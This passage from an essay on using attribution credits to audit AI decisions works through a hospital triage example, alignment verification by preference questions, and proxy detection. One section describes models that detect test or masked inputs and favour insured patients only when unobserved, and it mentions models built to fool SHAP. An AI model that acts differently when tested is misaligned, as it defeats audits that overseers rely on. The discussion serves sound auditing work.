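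A consideration can influence an agent's behaviour without affecting what the agent achieves. In the driving example, each move loses 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign influences which way the car turns but gets no credit for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, and seeing the arrow raises the expected reward from 4 to 9. In the version that uses only the arrow, the arrow gets credit for all 5 points.

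Attributing predictions can be even more misleading. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected reward is 0 in every position it meets. Every square gets 0 credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a line to avoid losing. Attributing the outcome instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line, because the agent might not block without seeing them. Several earlier studies attributed an agent's reward estimates. Here, that approach could lead a careless reader to think that nothing on the board matters.

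None of the three attributions identifies a goal, and Beechey and colleagues warn that credits do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning. In their Minesweeper example, some unopened squares that hide mines have negative credit for the outcome, possibly because seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They had to calculate a separate set of attributions to support this explanation. They also acknowledge that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the credits for two map coordinates and misinterpreted the result. A hospital's analyst could probably misinterpret incorrect credits in the same way.

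Their evidence consists of small examples whose credits they could calculate or closely estimate. The Minesweeper grid, for instance, has 16 squares and about 175,000 possible states. They did not test whether these explanations help users understand an agent better, and they call for user studies.

A defender of the comparison can reply that it doesn't always need to identify the model's goals. The hospital's designers don't want insurance to affect priority, whether the model's goal is to save lives or to conserve beds. For a prohibition like this, evidence that insurance influences the model's decisions is enough. Identifying the goal matters more when designers want to predict how a permitted factor will affect decisions in new situations.

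### Turning intent into numbers

Zero is also an unusually easy target to state. With a fixed baseline or independent draws, insurance gets 0 credit for every patient if the model never uses it. Other targets vary from case to case. Suppose the designers want clinical need to account for 80% of the score and waiting time for 20%. A patient who has just arrived gets no points for waiting, so clinical need accounts for her entire score. A patient with a sprained ankle who has waited five hours might get almost all his points for waiting. Both scores could be what the designers intended, although neither has the 80:20 split.

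The designers would therefore need a rule that gives the right credits for each patient. They could write a simple reference model and compute Owen values for both models with the same mask and partition. But with a reference model, the hospital could compare the two models' scores directly and would need Owen values only to show which consideration is responsible for a difference.

The designers may also disagree with each other, or be the wrong people to ask. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can specify a system's objectives completely, and that alignment always depends on whose objectives count. A system can perform well and be transparent while serving one group at another's expense. If the hospital's finance department wanted insured patients to have priority, the 6 points for insurance would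 match its intent, but uninsured patients would still have reason to object. The comparison can show that a system departs from a stated intention, but not whether the intention was acceptable.

People who can't state their intentions as numbers can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses such preferences to test whether a robot is aligned with a person, meaning that its policy earns as much reward as possible under the person's own reward function. The test doesn't need to recover the robot's exact reward function, since infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best policy.

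The method assumes that the robot always maximises some reward, and that both its reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same features. If $w$ contains the robot's weights, and $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the total features of two courses of action, the robot prefers $A$ when

$$w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) > 0.$$

Each question rules out some possible weights. A good test has enough questions to guarantee that every policy the robot ranks best is also best for the person.

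For triage, suppose clinical need is a whole number, insurance is 0 or 1, and the person cares only about need. Two questions are then enough to check that the robot will always choose the sicker patient. It must prefer an uninsured patient with a need of 8 to an insured one with a need of 7, and an insured patient with a need of 8 to an uninsured one with a need of 7. Together, these answers show that one point of need outweighs any preference the robot has for or against insured patients.

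But a robot with a weight of 1 for need and 0.5 for insurance passes this test, even though it always chooses an insured patient over an equally ill uninsured one. It is perfectly aligned by Brown and colleagues' definition, because the person's reward function scores equally ill patients the same. Designers who care about ties could find this preference with an attribution, which gives insurance 0.5 for every insured patient when the baseline is uninsured.

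Brown and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulation. They simulated a person's preferences from a known reward function and built tests from them. The best tests were 100% accurate at telling aligned reward functions from misaligned ones, and one of them needed only six questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences improved the tests little. In a pilot study with real human preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate. This supports the idea that designers can convey their intent without numbers, although this was harder with real preferences.

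They also prove that two test environments are enough to verify a robot's alignment across all environments with the same states and reward function, including unfamiliar ones, if the tester can construct any environment and observe the robot's entire policy there. Such a test could expose a reward for favouring insured patients on a full ward, provided the tester includes a full ward among the states. The result is theoretical, though, because it requires complete freedom to build the tests and a robot that always maximises the same reward.

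The assumption about shared features is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Brown and colleagues note that the features can be complicated, including ones learned by a neural network, and that a test may still be useful if the features match only roughly. But if a hospital's questions cover only need and insurance, they can't detect a preference that depends on another feature the model has learned.

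### Forbidden considerations that arrive by proxy

A model can favour insured patients without using their insurance entries. Suppose it adds 12 points for a referral from a private clinic, and the analyst puts referrals in the clinical group because they arrive with a doctor's notes. Half the patients have such a referral, and they are exactly the patients with private insurance. For an insured patient, the credits depend on the mask:

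| Mask | Referral | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline patient with neither | 12 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 3 | 3 |

Only conditional draws reveal the connection with insurance. But they can also assign credit to insurance in a model that uses only clinical need, if insured patients tend to be healthier. Someone therefore has to decide whether it is legitimate for the model to use the inputs that carry information about insurance.

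Mougan Navarro looks for proxies by comparing people instead. He says that a model treats two groups equally if the credits for its inputs have the same distribution in both. To test this, he trains a second model, called an inspector, to guess a person's group from the credits alone. The inspector's performance is measured by AUC, which here is the probability that it correctly tells a random member of one group from a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The method doesn't require correct answers for the original decisions, so it suits triage, where nobody may ever know what the right order was.

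He applied it to a model that predicts income from US census data, using race as the protected characteristic. These are some of the results:

| Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| People assigned to groups at random | 0.501 |
| Black and Mixed | 0.598 |
| White and Black | 0.620 |
| White and Other | 0.735 |
| Asian and Other | 0.795 |

The inspector did better than guessing for every pair of real groups. Its coefficients suggested that education was a strong proxy for race and that working hours mattered less.

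In a simulation with a known answer, one input was correlated with the protected characteristic. When the model used this input, three inspectors, trained separately on the credits, the model's outputs and the raw inputs, all detected the problem. When the model ignored the input, only the inspector trained on the raw inputs falsely reported one. Inspecting the credits therefore avoids faulting a model for patterns in its data that it doesn't use.

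Credits can also reveal differences between groups that don't appear in a model's outputs. In one of Mougan Navarro's examples, a model adds two features. In one social group, the first feature contains a quantity that averages 2 and the second contains one that averages −2. In the other group, the two quantities are swapped. Their total has the same distribution in both groups, so comparing outputs reveals no difference, much as the insurance features worth 5 and −5 cancel out. But measured against the average of the whole population, the first feature gets about 2 points of credit in one group and −2 in the other. (The thesis instead subtracts each group's own average, which leaves a difference only in the spread and shape of the credits.)

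Another of his examples shows why the protected characteristic's own credit isn't enough. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected characteristic is $x_1^2$. The characteristic's credit is 0 for everyone, under both independent and conditional draws. Knowing that the square is 4 doesn't change the expected output, because −2 and 2 are equally likely. But people whose square is 4 get outputs twice as far from 0 as people whose square is 1.

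The main difficulty with this definition of equal treatment is that groups can differ for good reasons. Uninsured patients may delay seeking help and arrive in a worse condition. A model that uses only clinical need would then give them more credit for clinical need, and an inspector could use those credits to predict who is uninsured. The model would fail the test even though it did what its designers wanted. Comparing patients with similar clinical need would be fairer, but someone would again have to decide which differences are legitimate. For the census model, the results show that credits differ by race, but the objection to using education needs a separate justification.

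### Systems that act differently when tested

So far the analyst has assumed that the system behaves the same way during analysis as in ordinary use. But a system might respond to signs that it is being tested, just as the triage model responded to a full ward. For instance, test patients could have unusual identification numbers, and a model could favour insured patients only when the numbers look real. Masking makes tests easier to detect, as models built to mislead SHAP have shown.

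Using recorded decisions instead of special test cases helps a little. The analyst can run the complete input again and check that the score matches the record. A different score would show that something about the rerun changed the model's behaviour. But a model that detects masked inputs and behaves differently only on those would pass this check. Brown and colleagues note that even when a robot doesn't treat tests differently, checking what it would do in a sample of situations can't rule out a false pass. If its policy is partly random, it may choose differently next time.

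Owen values are therefore most defensible as one of several checks that fail in different ways. For insurance, the simplest check is to change the insurance entries and rerun the model, which takes two evaluations per patient and shows the full 12-point difference. Owen values are more useful when the model has hundreds of inputs and nobody knows which ones to change. Preference questions can test how the model weighs one consideration against another, and records of actual waiting times can show whether insured patients are seen sooner than equally ill uninsured ones.

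If the designers train the model until a gap they have found disappears, it could learn to rely on private referrals instead of insurance entries, or to balance one insurance feature against another. Credit is also a questionable training target in general. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study a different game, in which several agents share the blame for a poor joint result. A coalition's worth is how much the result would improve if its members switched to their best policies while the other agents kept theirs unchanged. They show that an agent's Shapley share of the blame can rise when its behaviour improves the result.

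In an invented example, two agents earn 10 points if both cooperate, but the second refuses. If the first agent keeps trying to cooperate, the pair earns nothing. If it works alone, the pair earns 1 point whatever the second agent does. Switching to working alone therefore improves the joint result, but it raises the first agent's blame from 0.5 to 4.5, because the second agent can no longer bring the total to 10 by cooperating. Training the first agent to minimise its blame would teach it to keep offering cooperation to a partner that always refuses.
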